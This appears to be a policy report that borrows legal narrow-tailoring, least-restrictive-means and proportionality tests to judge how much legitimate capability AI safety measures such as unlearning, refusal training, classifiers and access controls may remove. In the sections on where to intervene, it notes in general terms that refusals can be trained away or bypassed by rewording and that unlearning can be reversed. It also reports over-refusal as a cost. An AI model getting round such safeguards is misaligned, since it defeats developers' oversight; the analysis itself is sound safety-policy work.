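# Legal tests of narrow tailoring as standards for how much legitimate capability an AI safety measure may remove

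## Removing capabilities from AI models, and the legal tests for restrictions

Companies that build large AI models, and governments that regulate them, sometimes decide that a model should not help with certain tasks, such as making a biological weapon or breaking into a computer network. A capability removal is any measure that stops a model, or most of its users, from doing such a class of tasks. These measures can also block legitimate work. For example, vaccine makers grow viruses in bulk and need to know how to get more virus out of each batch of cultured cells. Somebody planning to spread a disease could need the same information and might ask for it in the same way, so removing the model's ability to answer would affect both users.

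Knowledge of this kind is dual use, meaning that people can use it for good or harm. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, warns in its report on safeguards that removing all dual-use content from training data would severely degrade a model's usefulness in science, medicine and security. Developers therefore remove some of it, and how much to remove is an open question. Courts have worked on a similar question for decades, asking whether a law that restricts speech for a good reason restricts more than that reason requires. Their tests offer a way to judge capability removal too, as long as it is clear where they apply as law and where they are only an analogy.

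The target capability is the ability a developer wants to remove. Collateral loss is the loss of legitimate abilities or uses along with it. Much of this loss affects neighbouring knowledge, which is harmless material close in subject to the target. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* illustrates this with a test set that includes 144 benign biology prompts, some of which touch on risky topics, that a model should always answer. Other prompts cover work that a model should help with only when the user is a verified researcher.

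### Five places to intervene

Developers can restrict a model's capabilities at five points between collecting its training text and answering a customer. The earliest is the training data, where developers use automated classifiers and keyword filters to find documents on, say, weapons development and delete them before the model learns from them. *Position: Capability Control Should be a Separate Goal From Alignment* (Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2026) points out that a filter must catch nearly every document that teaches the ability. Even then, a model may work out the dangerous method from the harmless chemistry or biology that remains. Emerging evidence reviewed in the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) suggests that filtering works better against complex abilities, such as helping to develop weapons, than against simple ones, such as writing offensive text.

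After training, a developer can alter a model's weights, the numbers that hold what it has learned. Unlearning does this selectively, for instance by training the model further to overwrite one body of knowledge while preserving the rest. It costs far less than training again from scratch, but it is fragile. The Forum notes that further training on a small dataset may restore the removed ability, and that a model may infer the missing knowledge from related material.

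Refusal training teaches a model to decline harmful requests without removing the knowledge needed to answer them. The developer shows the model examples of refusals or rewards it for refusing. Outsiders who can retrain the model can sometimes undo this training with a few dozen harmful examples, and those who can't retrain it can get past the refusals by cleverly rewording their requests. When developers push harder against such tricks, the model starts to over-refuse, turning down ordinary medical questions.

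Classifiers are separate from the model and screen its inputs and outputs. Some are themselves language models, and others are small programs, called probes, that read the model's internal activity. When a classifier flags an exchange, the system can block the answer, alter it or pass the case to a human reviewer. The developer can adjust the threshold for flagging, and a stricter one misses fewer harmful requests but blocks more harmless ones.

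Access rules settle who may use which abilities. Under verified access, for example, a developer might check medical researchers' identities and then give them a version of the model with fewer limits on discussing pathogens. Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, proposes refusing borderline questions by default and allowing them by category, with an identity check for moderate-risk topics and a biosafety certificate for high-risk ones. One such borderline question is which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognise. A system can't determine the asker's purpose from the wording alone. However, the scheme ties real names to sensitive questions and could shut out researchers in countries that issue no suitable certificate.

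### Removing knowledge and withholding it

Data filtering and unlearning aim to remove knowledge, while refusals, classifiers and access rules withhold it. A developer can give a withheld ability to a vetted user, such as the vaccine maker, the same day, or loosen a classifier that blocks too much. If the model never acquired the ability, no user has it, and restoring it requires more training. But withholding works only while the developer controls the system. Anyone who downloads published weights can discard the classifier and train the refusals away, so Siddiqui and colleagues regard control of the training data as the most robust defence for open models.

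*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) proposes that an ability counts as removed when restoring it would take about as many resources as creating it in a model that never had it. Much of what is called unlearning fails this standard because it only hides the knowledge. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) explains why removal is so hard. A model has no equivalent of a database row that can be deleted, so the one sure way to remove a document's influence is to train a new model without it. Even that guarantees nothing about outputs, because models generalise. A model trained without any copyrighted pictures of Spiderman could still draw something very like him.

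Collateral loss also results from entanglement, which occurs when target and legitimate abilities rest on the same knowledge and nobody can separate them cleanly. Interpretability researchers, who study the inner workings of models, had long suspected that entanglement makes unlearning more damaging. Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt provided the first controlled evidence for this in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026), using small models that differed in how much structure biology shared with everything else. *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (2026) calls the resulting damage to nearby harmless tasks "concept bleeding". Barez and colleagues argue in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2025) that dual-use knowledge prevents reliable selective removal, and that unlearning is better suited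 to deleting data than to controlling abilities.

### Two disputes over terms

Researchers disagree about what "unlearning" should mean, and the disagreement affects what counts as a loss. *Position: The Term "Machine Unlearning" Is Overused in LLMs* (Yoon, Jun and No, 2026) would reserve the word for making a model indistinguishable from one trained from scratch without a precisely listed part of the training data, called the forget set. Because training involves chance, the definition compares the distributions of models that the two methods could produce. The approximate version requires the distance between these distributions to stay below a chosen tolerance. On this view, teaching a model to refuse questions about bombs is not unlearning. Someone must first decide whether the ban covers only step-by-step instructions or also much of chemistry, and that is a policy choice that can't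 be settled by listing documents.

"Unlearning" is commonly used more loosely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses it for algorithms that suppress abilities related to biological threats. Bogen and colleagues note that the term now covers both removing data and suppressing outputs, though they warn against confusing the two. Yoon and colleagues accept that an umbrella term could work if writers add qualifiers and tie each one to a stated guarantee.

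Under the strict definition, unlearning fails if the model keeps a useful skill it gained from the forget set. A developer using unlearning as a safety measure, by contrast, wants to remove one ability and keep every useful skill that came from the same documents. The idea of collateral loss makes sense only under this second aim. From here on, "unlearning" therefore has the broad sense of changing a trained model's weights so that it loses a chosen ability. The strict definition still shows why it is useful to name the comparison model before claiming any loss.

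The other dispute concerns alignment, the effort to make a model follow human intentions and values. Siddiqui and colleagues want developers to treat capability control as a separate goal. An aligned model's answers should depend on context, and attackers exploit this by presenting a harmful request as coursework. The position paper defines capability control as setting hard limits that hold in every context and withstand deliberate attempts to bypass them. Such a limit would cover detailed guidance on making a human pathogen more lethal.

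Critics might reply that a fully aligned model would refuse such requests anyway. Siddiqui and colleagues answer that dependence on context is the weak point, so a backstop must not rely on it. A harder objection is that knowledge in a large model is too interconnected for any piece to be removed without harming general reasoning. Siddiqui and colleagues acknowledge that perfect removal is difficult, but argue that making the ability harder to recover still reduces the threat from most attackers, whose resources are limited.

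Separating capability control from alignment would make collateral loss easier to measure. Developers usually train for alignment and for refusals in one process, which makes it hard to tell which caused a drop in performance. Siddiqui and colleagues conjecture that capability control causes most of it, and cite needless refusals as a sign. They don't test this experimentally, but a developer who ran the two processes separately could. Hard limits are less suited to dual-use work. A ban in every context is appropriate for instructions for raising lethality, but the same ban on the question about cell cultures would permanently shut out the vaccine maker.

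### The legal tests in plain words

The following tests are established law, though judges disagree about how to apply them. How strictly American courts apply them (the "level of scrutiny") depends on what a law restricts.

Narrow tailoring requires a restriction to fit its purpose closely and burden little else. Suppose a town wants patients in its hospital to sleep. A ban on amplified music within two streets of the hospital after ten at night fits that purpose, but a ban on music in every park at all hours is too broad. A rule can also be underinclusive, meaning that it leaves untouched much of the harm given as the reason for it. The town's rule would be underinclusive if it silenced buskers but let lorries unload under the wards at three in the morning. According to an article in Lawfare, a legal-affairs publication, the strictest version of the test requires the government to show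 that a law is "narrowly tailored to serve compelling state interests", and laws rarely survive it.

The least restrictive means test is harder to pass. The government must show that no less burdensome measure would achieve the purpose as well. *AI Speech Is Protected but Not Immune from Liability*, from the American Enterprise Institute, sets out this requirement for laws on chatbot speech. A library could search every visitor's bag to prevent theft. If alarm tags in the books would stop as many thefts, the searches fail the test even if they work well, because the tags burden visitors less.

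A rule is overbroad if it forbids a substantial amount of protected activity relative to its legitimate reach. For example, a city might try to stop threats by making it an offence to post any message that upsets a neighbour. That law would also cover complaints about parking, bad reviews of the local bakery and most political argument. An American court can strike down such a law as a whole, even at the request of someone whose own message was a threat, because people who fear punishment may keep lawful opinions to themselves. But the challenger has to show that the excess is substantial and occurs in real life, not just in fanciful hypotheticals. By the same standard, a few wrongly refused virology questions are little evidence that an AI safeguard is overbroad until someone compares them with the harmful requests it stops.

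Courts in Europe and Canada, and human rights bodies, use a proportionality test, which a measure must pass on suitability, necessity, and the balance of benefit against harm. For example, a landlord might put a camera in the hallway because parcels keep disappearing. The camera is suitable if it would reduce the thefts, and necessary if a less intrusive measure, such as a locked parcel box, would not work equally well. The parcels saved must also justify keeping a permanent record of every tenant's visitors. For restrictions on expression, human rights law places this test inside a wider one, which the Global Network Initiative's *Policy Brief on Government Interventions in AI* summarises as legality, legitimacy, and necessity or proportionality.

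### A borrowed standard

US constitutional tests bind governments, including courts applying ordinary liability law. The Free Speech Center's *How Does the First Amendment Govern Liability for AI* explains that in 1964 the Supreme Court treated a libel award between private parties as an exercise of state power. A statute ordering developers to filter virology out of their training data could have to pass these tests, to the extent that training or using a model counts as protected speech. A company that filters the same data on its own initiative has no legal duty to meet the tests, so they serve only as a borrowed standard for its choices.

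Human rights law is in a similar position. The Future of Free Speech, a research organisation, acknowledged in *Freedom of Expression in Generative AI* (2023) that international standards do not apply directly to private companies, but still used them as a benchmark for chatbot policies. There is some basis for this, since global standards of corporate responsibility call on companies to respect human rights norms, as Aswad notes in The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a law blog.

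*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) already applies the three parts of proportionality to a private decision about AI, an online platform's choice to block AI agents acting for a user. It accepts only concrete risks as grounds for blocking, supported either by incidents and audits or by safety testing that establishes a credible way for harm to occur. It treats speculative "what if" scenarios as plausibly illegitimate grounds. Capability removal needs a similar rule, since developers often act before anyone has been harmed.

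*AI Usage Policies Should Be Aligned with International Human Rights Law* (Calvet-Bademunt, 2026), a position paper, comes closest to offering a ready-made procedure. It turns legality, legitimacy and necessity into criteria that an engineering team can check. It applied them to the public policies of eight leading providers and found vague prohibitions, thin accounts of the harm in question and little discussion of less restrictive alternatives. However, the rules it reviewed concerned disinformation, and a company can rewrite a usage policy in a day. *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), by the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, examined how models behave in practice. The Board asked ten commercial models for flyers and poems criticising governments. They refused 14% of requests about countries with permissive speech laws and 34% of requests about countries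 with restrictive ones. The Board could not establish the cause, and because the requests were for political speech, there was little reason to consider the refused material dangerous.

American constitutional scholarship on AI is mostly about whether AI output is speech at all. Salib (2024) argues in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* that it is not, with safety laws in mind. Barthold (2026) argues in *Why the First Amendment Protects Artificial Intelligence* that it is, and that a developer's choice of training data and guardrails is also protected. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, examine how courts would treat government licensing of models and secrecy rules for AI research. Bogen and colleagues bring lawyers and computer scientists together to ask whether unlearning can satisfy copyright, privacy and safety demands. None of these works applies narrow tailoring or proportionality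 to the amount of legitimate capability that a safeguard may remove, and no other published work is known to do so. The procedure below is this report's own proposal, drawn from legal and technical sources.

The assessor of a restriction first decides how strict the test should be, based on what the restriction takes away and from whom. The assessor then defines the target capability and checks that removing it lowers the model's uplift, which is what the model adds to a wrongdoer's abilities beyond other available tools. Next, the assessor measures how much neighbouring knowledge the model loses and how many legitimate requests are blocked for each harmful request stopped, then compares the restriction with less restrictive alternatives. If the restriction passes, the developer or government provides for exemptions, notice, appeal and an expiry date, and writes a record of the assessment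 that outsiders can check.

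## Choosing how strict the test should be

Before measuring anything, the assessor has to decide how strong a justification the restriction needs. This choice often determines the outcome, because American courts uphold nearly every law under their lightest test and strike down nearly all under their heaviest.

### Three levels of scrutiny

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Free Speech Coalition, Inc. v. Paxton* (2025) sets out three levels of review for laws that restrict speech. Courts use rational-basis review when a law restricts only speech the Constitution does not protect, such as fraud. They use intermediate scrutiny when a law restricts protected speech for reasons unrelated to its content, as a noise limit does. They use strict scrutiny when a law targets speech because of its subject or message.

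| Level | Interest required | Fit required | Who carries the burden of proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational basis | Any legitimate interest | Some conceivable set of facts would make the law a reasonable means | The challenger, who must rule out every such set of facts |
| Intermediate | An important interest unrelated to suppressing speech | The law burdens no more speech than necessary, or not substantially more | The government, though courts respect its reasonable predictions |
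| Strict | A compelling interest | The law is the least restrictive means of achieving the interest | The government, against a presumption that the law is invalid |

The levels of scrutiny differ greatly in how much evidence a court demands. In 1968 the Supreme Court upheld a New York law against selling sexual magazines to minors, although it doubted that the legislature's finding of harm was an accepted scientific fact. The Constitution did not protect such sales, so the state did not need stronger evidence. In 2011 California defended a ban on selling violent video games to minors with disputed psychological research. The Court applied strict scrutiny and refused to defer to the state's view of the science. Inconclusive evidence that a model helps people build weapons would satisfy the most lenient test but fail the strictest.

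The boundaries are less clear than they appear in the table. When a law regulates conduct and burdens speech only incidentally, the Supreme Court has sometimes applied intermediate scrutiny and sometimes a standard close to rational basis (Congressional Research Service, 2025).

### What "narrowly tailored" requires

Courts use the phrase "narrowly tailored" at both of the higher levels, but the requirement is less strict at the intermediate one. In *Ward v. Rock Against Racism* (1989), New York City required bands at an open-air stage in Central Park to use the city's sound system and technician, so that the music would not disturb the neighbours. An appeals court struck the rule down because the city had gentler ways to control the volume. The Supreme Court reversed that decision, holding that the existence of a gentler alternative does not by itself invalidate a content-neutral rule. Such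 a rule is narrowly tailored if the government's interest would be served less effectively without it and the rule is not substantially broader than necessary.

*Board of Trustees v. Fox*, from the same year, extended this reasoning to advertising. The State University of New York barred most businesses from its dormitories, and campus police arrested a saleswoman who was demonstrating housewares at a party in a student's room. The Supreme Court required the university to prove that its rule was a reasonable fit with its aims and had a scope in proportion to them, but not that it was the least restrictive means.

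*Holt v. Hobbs* (2015) shows the strictest form of the test, which in that case came from a statute protecting prisoners' religious practice. Arkansas forbade a Muslim prisoner to grow a half-inch beard, arguing that he could hide contraband in it or shave it off to disguise himself. The statute required the state to show that it had no other means of preventing this. The Court ruled unanimously for the prisoner. Guards could search a beard as they already searched hair and clothing, and they could photograph prisoners with and without one. Many other prison systems allowed such beards, and Arkansas could not explain why its own prisons were different. Under this form of the test, a developer would have to explain why a rival's less restrictive safeguard would not work on its own model.

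### How recent rulings chose a level

The U.S. Supreme Court's *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025) upheld a law that banned the video app unless its Chinese parent company sold it. The Court assumed, without deciding, that the law had to pass a free speech test. It chose intermediate scrutiny because the government wanted to stop China from collecting data on 170 million American users, an aim unrelated to what people said on the app. TikTok proposed gentler measures, including disclosure rules and limits on data sharing, but the Court answered that intermediate scrutiny gives the government latitude to choose among measures. The size of the audience did not make the test stricter. Justice Gorsuch agreed with the result but had serious reservations about calling the law content neutral, and he worried that disputes over levels of scrutiny can obscure the underlying question.

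*Paxton* concerned a Texas law requiring websites with a large share of sexual material to check that visitors are adults. The trial court had applied strict scrutiny, and the appeals court had applied rational-basis review. The U.S. Supreme Court chose the level between them, intermediate scrutiny, by six votes to three. It reasoned that states may keep such material from children and so may also check ages, and that the burden on adults is incidental because they can still see the material once they prove their age. The earlier cases that applied strict scrutiny involved laws that banned the material for adults too. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, criticised the Court for applying different levels of scrutiny to burdens and bans.

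For AI, verified access resembles the burden of the Texas age check, while removing an ability from the model for everyone resembles a ban. However, the Texas ruling relied on a long-recognised power to keep sexual material from children. No court has recognised a similar power to keep virology from adults who have not shown a credential.

In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026), a counsellor who offered only talk therapy challenged Colorado's ban on therapy meant to change a minor's sexual orientation or gender identity. The lower courts had treated the ban as a rule about professional conduct and applied rational-basis review. The Court held 8–1 that this was too lenient. Colorado allowed counsellors to support a client's gender transition but not to help a client who wanted to reverse a transition, so the law favoured one viewpoint, and calling the counsellor's words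 a "treatment" did not change that. The Court sent the case back for more demanding review. Justice Jackson dissented, arguing that the state was regulating medical care and restricted speech only incidentally.

Justice Kagan joined the majority but wrote that a law restricting a subject in medical speech without taking sides would raise "a different and more difficult question". The Court has often relaxed its review of such laws when it saw no realistic danger that the government was suppressing ideas. Her point matters more for AI than the holding does, because a ban on explaining how to make a virus more lethal also restricts a subject, and it is hard to identify an opinion that it silences.

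The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia's *NetChoice v. Jones* (2026) shows how exemptions can raise the level of scrutiny. Virginia limited children under 16 to one hour a day on each social media service unless a parent changed the limit. The law exempted services devoted mainly to news, sports, entertainment or shopping, so officials had to look at the topic of a service's content to know whether it had broken the law. That made the law content based, so the court applied strict scrutiny. The court found that protecting children was a compelling interest, but that the law was probably not narrowly tailored. It required adults to prove their age, and it let a teenager watch two hours of religious programmes on a streaming service but not a church service of the same length on YouTube. The court thought the law would probably fail intermediate scrutiny as well.

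That ruling was a preliminary injunction, which rests on a prediction of who will win. An appeals court heard Virginia's case in late October 2026, and one judge suggested he would keep the injunction (Law360, *4th Circ. Judge Sees 'Big Brother' In Va. Social Media Limits*). Another appeals court has sided with the states on similar laws. It let Florida enforce its restrictions (Law360, *11th Circ. Says Fla. Can Enforce Social Media Teen Ban*) and rejected a challenge to Georgia's law (Reason, *Eleventh Circuit Rejects Netchoice's Challenge to Georgia Law*, 2026).

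In these cases the level of scrutiny depended largely on whether the government had singled out a subject or an opinion. This distinction is of little use for ranking AI safeguards, because a developer that removes a dangerous ability always selects by subject. Applied literally, it would put every capability removal under strict scrutiny, whether the removal covered one laboratory protocol or the whole of microbiology. The assessor needs another way to distinguish narrow removals from broad ones.

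### Proportionality in Canada and Europe

Canadian and European courts use a test that includes a direct comparison of a measure's harms and benefits. The Canadian version comes from *R v Oakes* (1986). Police had found David Oakes with eight small vials of hashish oil, and a statute presumed that anyone caught with a drug meant to sell it unless he proved otherwise. The Supreme Court of Canada required the government to justify this limit on the presumption of innocence on the balance of probabilities. The government first had to show that the objective was important enough to justify limiting a right. It then had to show that the measure was rationally connected to the objective, impaired the right as little as possible, and had harmful effects in proportion to what it achieved. The government failed to show a rational connection, because having a small amount of a drug does not suggest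 that a person sells it.

Article 52(1) of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights sets similar conditions. A limit on a right must have a basis in law, be necessary and proportionate, and genuinely serve a general interest that the EU recognises or protect other people's rights. It must also respect the essence of the right, so a measure that destroys the core of a right fails however great its benefits.

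The final balancing step can change the result. Suppose a developer can prevent one kind of misuse only by removing all virology from a model. The removal would cut a tiny risk by a tenth, and 50,000 researchers would lose a tool they use every day. If preventing the misuse is a compelling interest, the removal could pass American strict scrutiny, because no less restrictive measure works as well. Under *Oakes*, a court would still have to ask whether so small a reduction in risk justifies the researchers' loss. American judges sometimes weigh harms and benefits this way when they decide whether an interest is compelling, but strict scrutiny has no separate step for it.

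Critics say the balancing step gives judges too much freedom. Justice Scalia objected to a balancing test in a 1988 case about interstate commerce, comparing it to judging whether a line is longer than a rock is heavy. The objection has some force here too, since lost research and a lower risk of attack can't be measured in the same unit. But a developer that removes an ability has already made this comparison, at least implicitly. A separate balancing step makes the developer state its reasoning so others can dispute it.

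### A rule for model restrictions

No court has adopted the following rule, which is a proposal by analogy. The assessor answers four questions about the restriction:

- **Breadth:** does it remove a whole subject, such as virology, instead of a few defined tasks?
- **People:** does it affect the general public or most of a profession?
- **Irreversibility:** if the restriction turns out to be a mistake, would the developer need to retrain the model, or be unable to restore the ability at all?
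- **Substitutes:** do the affected users lack another tool that does the work about as well?

If every answer is no, the developer needs only a plausible account of the danger and of how the restriction reduces it. If one or two answers are yes, the intermediate level applies, and the developer must produce evidence that the restriction works and removes little more than necessary. If three or four are yes, the strict level applies, and the developer must also show that no less restrictive measure would reduce the danger as much. The last step of *Oakes* applies at both higher levels. Following *Chiles*, a restriction that removes one side of a dispute must meet the strict level, whatever the other answers are.

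At the two higher levels, the developer bears the burden of proof because it has the model, the test results and the records of blocked requests. At the lightest level, a critic has to show that the developer's account is implausible.

Each question has some basis in law, though no American court combines them to choose a level. Breadth matters because courts object to laws that cover more than they need to. *Ward* also required the city to leave performers other ways to reach an audience, which resembles the question about substitutes. Irreversibility resembles the irreparable harm that a plaintiff must show to get a preliminary injunction. The number of people affected has the weakest basis, since the Court did not raise the level in *TikTok* even though the law affected 170 million users. It belongs in the rule because a mistake that affects more people does more damage, and courts weigh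 such damage at the last step of the *Oakes* test.

Applying the strict test to every safety measure would be simpler but too demanding. A developer that tightened a filter for a week after discovering an attack would need as much proof as one that permanently deleted a field of knowledge. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* does apply the strict test to platforms that block AI agents, allowing only the least restrictive means available. Assessors could reasonably disagree about where to set the cut-offs between levels. The assessor should fix them before seeing any results, so that nobody can choose a level to get the answer they want.

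### Three restrictions under the rule

In the first example, a developer uses unlearning to remove virology from a model and then publishes the weights. The restriction covers a whole subject and affects everyone who downloads the model, and the developer can't restore the ability in copies it no longer controls. These three yes answers put the removal at the strict level, even if researchers could use another model instead.

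If any laboratory that needs the knowledge can train it back in because unlearning is fragile, a wrongdoer with similar skills could do the same, and the measure would offer less protection. The developer therefore can't dismiss the lost capability as recoverable while claiming a safety benefit that depends on the removal being permanent. If the developer had removed only a short list of methods for making viruses more dangerous, the count would fall to two, or to three if no other tool could do the legitimate work that needs those methods.

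A classifier with fallback usually needs less justification. Suppose a company uses a classifier to send questions about growing dangerous viruses from its hosted model to an older, less capable one. The answer to the question about people is yes, because many people use the service. The other answers are no, because the classifier covers only a few tasks, the company can adjust it the same day, and the older model still answers. One yes puts the measure at the intermediate level. If vaccine researchers can't use the older model's answers, it is not a real substitute, but the measure stays at the intermediate level with two yeses. If the company then also widened the classifier to cover all of biology, a third yes would bring the measure under the strict test. The same technique can therefore fall under either test, depending on what users lose.

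The third case is a government order that forbids every AI company in the country to let its models discuss a class of computer attacks. If the order restricts protected speech, which is a separate question, courts would probably treat it as content based and start from strict scrutiny, though Justice Kagan's concurrence could support a lighter test. An order that suspended a model because thieves could easily steal its weights would be closer to *TikTok*, since the reason would not depend on the content of the model's output. The proposed rule can add to a government's legal obligations but can't reduce them. It would often add to them, because an order to every company affects all their users and leaves them no other lawful supplier, whereas customers of a company that restricts only its own model can go to a competitor.

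### Deference when the feared harm is catastrophic

The rule requires the most proof for the broadest restrictions, which a government or developer may want most when it fears a catastrophe. Requiring that much proof could be a mistake, because nobody can run an experiment to find out whether a model would help someone start a pandemic, and waiting for a real case would mean accepting the harm the restriction is supposed to prevent.

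*Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010) is the main precedent for relaxing the test. A federal law banned "material support" for designated terrorist groups, and the challengers wanted to teach two such groups to settle disputes peacefully under international law. The Supreme Court upheld the ban even for this teaching, reasoning that peaceful help can free a group's resources for violence and make the group look legitimate. It accepted the government's assessment of that danger without requiring proof that this particular teaching would have those effects. In *Paxton*, the Court said *Holder* was the only First Amendment case in which it had held that a law triggered strict scrutiny and passed, and it called that application of strict scrutiny unusual because of the deference involved.

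The Supreme Court went further in the *TikTok* case by not requiring the government to show that China had already used the app to obtain Americans' data. A reasonable inference from substantial evidence was enough, and that evidence included China's long record of collecting data on Americans by other means. The appeals court had assumed that strict scrutiny applied and still upheld the law on national security grounds, so deference to the government can matter as much as the level of scrutiny.

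The argument against deference is that a court has nothing left to examine if it accepts an official's word that a danger exists, that the measure reduces it and that nothing gentler would work. Justice Breyer, dissenting in *Humanitarian Law Project*, argued that the government had not shown how teaching peaceful advocacy would help terrorists. In *Holt*, the Supreme Court refused to simply take officials' word, even on prison security. It respected their expertise but still required them to explain why a half-inch beard was a threat.

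A workable compromise is for an assessor to give weight to an informed forecast of how likely and severe a catastrophe is, as long as the forecast rests on stated evidence. There is much less reason to defer on how much legitimate capability a model has lost or whether a narrower safeguard works as well, because a developer can test both. Private developers also have a weaker claim to deference than Congress or the president, who have constitutional responsibility for national security and answer to voters. If a developer knows its model better than any official does, it should be able to produce the evidence.

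A draft federal bill would leave the government much less room. Anthropic had been circulating the bill in Congress when Politico published it in October 2026. Under the draft, the government could block a model only by showing a court an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). The government would bear the burden of proof, as in strict scrutiny, but it would also have to show that the danger is close in time, which strict scrutiny does not generally require. The government would probably have failed such a test in *TikTok*, where it relied on what China might do later. The requirement is hardest to apply to open models, because nobody can recall published weights, so blocking a model once an attack was imminent would no longer prevent it. A court could instead ask whether the last chance to prevent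 the harm is imminent, even if the harm is years away.

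## Defining the danger and checking that removal reduces it

Under any level of scrutiny, the assessor needs to know what the restriction is for. Suppose a developer removes virology from a model "to prevent misuse of biology". That purpose is so vague that almost any removal would serve it, so nobody could show that this one went too far or failed to help.

### Writing a purpose statement

The developer should specify whom it wants to stop, what task it wants to prevent, what harm would follow, and how much the model adds to the tools they already have. For virology, the statement might read: "We want to stop people without laboratory training from getting step-by-step help with growing a listed human pathogen. Such help could lead to an outbreak, and it goes well beyond what a search engine and today's downloadable models provide."

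These details determine what the assessor should measure. Help that makes a beginner competent may be worthless to a professor of virology, so the developer has to test the model with beginners. The task determines which questions belong in the test and which cover neighbouring knowledge, such as how vaccines work. The harm affects how much collateral loss the assessor should accept, since preventing an outbreak justifies more than preventing a ruined experiment. Because the danger is defined by comparison with existing tools, the control group should use those tools without the model. The developer should also write down in advance what result would lead it to lift the restriction.

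A narrow statement of the danger leaves some threats out, such as misuse by a trained biologist or misuse of a pathogen missing from the list. The developer can add statements to cover them, but each needs its own evidence. Proof that beginners get dangerous help with one pathogen doesn't justify removing a whole field from the model because experts might misuse it.

### Showing an actual problem

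In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Assn.* (2011), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down California's law on violent video games and showed how much evidence strict scrutiny requires. The state had to identify an "actual problem" and show that restricting speech was necessary to solve it. California admitted it could not show a direct causal link between violent games and harm to minors. Its studies mostly found correlations, and the effects were tiny. In one study, children who had just played a violent game were more likely to complete "explo_e" as "explode" than as "explore". The state's main expert conceded that television violence had effects of about the same size, and that Bugs Bunny cartoons did too. Justice Alito, joined by Chief Justice Roberts, would have struck the law down because its terms were not precise enough.

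Calvert, Bunker and Bissell suggest that the Court's majority set the bar for social science evidence "perhaps too high", and contrast its approach with Justice Breyer's more deferential dissent. A reasonable version of the test for AI would accept a demonstration that the model makes the harmful task easier, even if no criminal has used it yet.

Such demonstrations exist for cybersecurity. Software makers sometimes publish a security fix before users receive the update. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Lee (2026) used GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai that anyone can download, to turn such fixes for the Firefox browser into working one-click attacks on six releases, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each. This links the model to the ability to attack, though it doesn't show how often criminals use it this way.

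Evidence of real-world harm is also growing. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) describes a wave of critical vulnerability disclosures in October 2026 as when AI's cyber risks began to materialise. But disclosures aren't evidence of attacks in themselves, and defenders often publish flaws so that others can fix them. Lambert also warns against reading too much into thefts from cryptocurrency firms, which were hacked many times before capable AI existed.

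### When a restriction leaves part of the danger alone

California's law also failed because it was underinclusive. It restricted games but not cartoons or pictures of guns, even though their measured effects were similar, and it let a child have any violent game if one parent, aunt or uncle agreed. In *Brown*, the Court said this raised doubts about whether the state was really pursuing the interest it claimed.

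A critic could say the same of one company's limits on its own model. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, the safety nonprofit SaferAI found that the downloadable model GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber or dual-use biology tasks in its evaluation. A wrongdoer refused by another model could use GLM-5.2 instead.

The standard reply comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Williams-Yulee v. The Florida Bar* (2015). Florida elects its trial judges but forbids candidates to ask for campaign money personally. Lanell Williams-Yulee, a candidate for county judge, signed a letter asking voters for donations, and the state bar disciplined her. She argued that the rule was pointless because a candidate's committee could still ask for money and the candidate could still write thank-you notes to donors. The Court upheld the rule,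 reasoning that a state "need not address all aspects of a problem in one fell swoop" and may start with the most pressing part. A rule is at fault when the conduct it leaves out damages the state's interest in a comparable way. The opinion applied strict scrutiny, but the part choosing that standard lacked a majority, which may be why the Court later counted the law in *Holder* as the only one it had upheld under strict scrutiny.

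This reply has limits. *Williams-Yulee and the Anomaly of Campaign Finance Law* criticises the Court for relaxing its usual tailoring analysis to uphold the rule. Calvert notes in *Underinclusivity and the First Amendment* that lawmakers may proceed step by step, but that courts may strike down a law if the step is too small to reduce the harm.

For AI, the assessor should separate gaps in a restriction that the developer controls from gaps that it doesn't. If a company blocks exploit writing in its chat app but sells the same ability to anonymous software customers, that casts doubt on its stated purpose. A rival's model that writes exploits is not evidence of insincerity, because the company can't control it. The rival's model still matters, because its availability may mean that the company's model gives attackers no additional help. A government can regulate both companies, so it should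 have to explain why it restricted only one.

### Four categories of cyber use

In July 2026, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published a detailed account of what its cybersecurity classifiers should block. The company was then restoring access to Claude Fable 5, which a government order had restricted in June. The account divides uses into four categories.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
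|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems, writing malware, sending stolen data out of a network | Block all requests |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, developing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models can't easily find | Block until Anthropic has better ways to limit access to known good users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools already find, testing encryption protocols for research | Allow many requests but block a large fraction as a precaution |
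| Benign | Secure coding, debugging, installing patches, analysing logs, taking malware apart to study it | Allow, treating any block as a probable false positive |

Anthropic puts a task in the prohibited category if it helps attackers far more than defenders, is overtly criminal, or contributes to very serious harm. Tasks in the high-risk category are part of a security professional's ordinary work. A penetration tester, for instance, breaks into a client's network to find its weaknesses, and differs from a criminal intruder in having the client's permission.

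This list does well on tasks when measured against the purpose statement. It also accounts for uplift in software vulnerabilities, since finding one counts as high risk only if other widely available models would struggle to find it. That test may be hard to apply when a user first submits code, because nobody knows yet how hard its flaws are to find.

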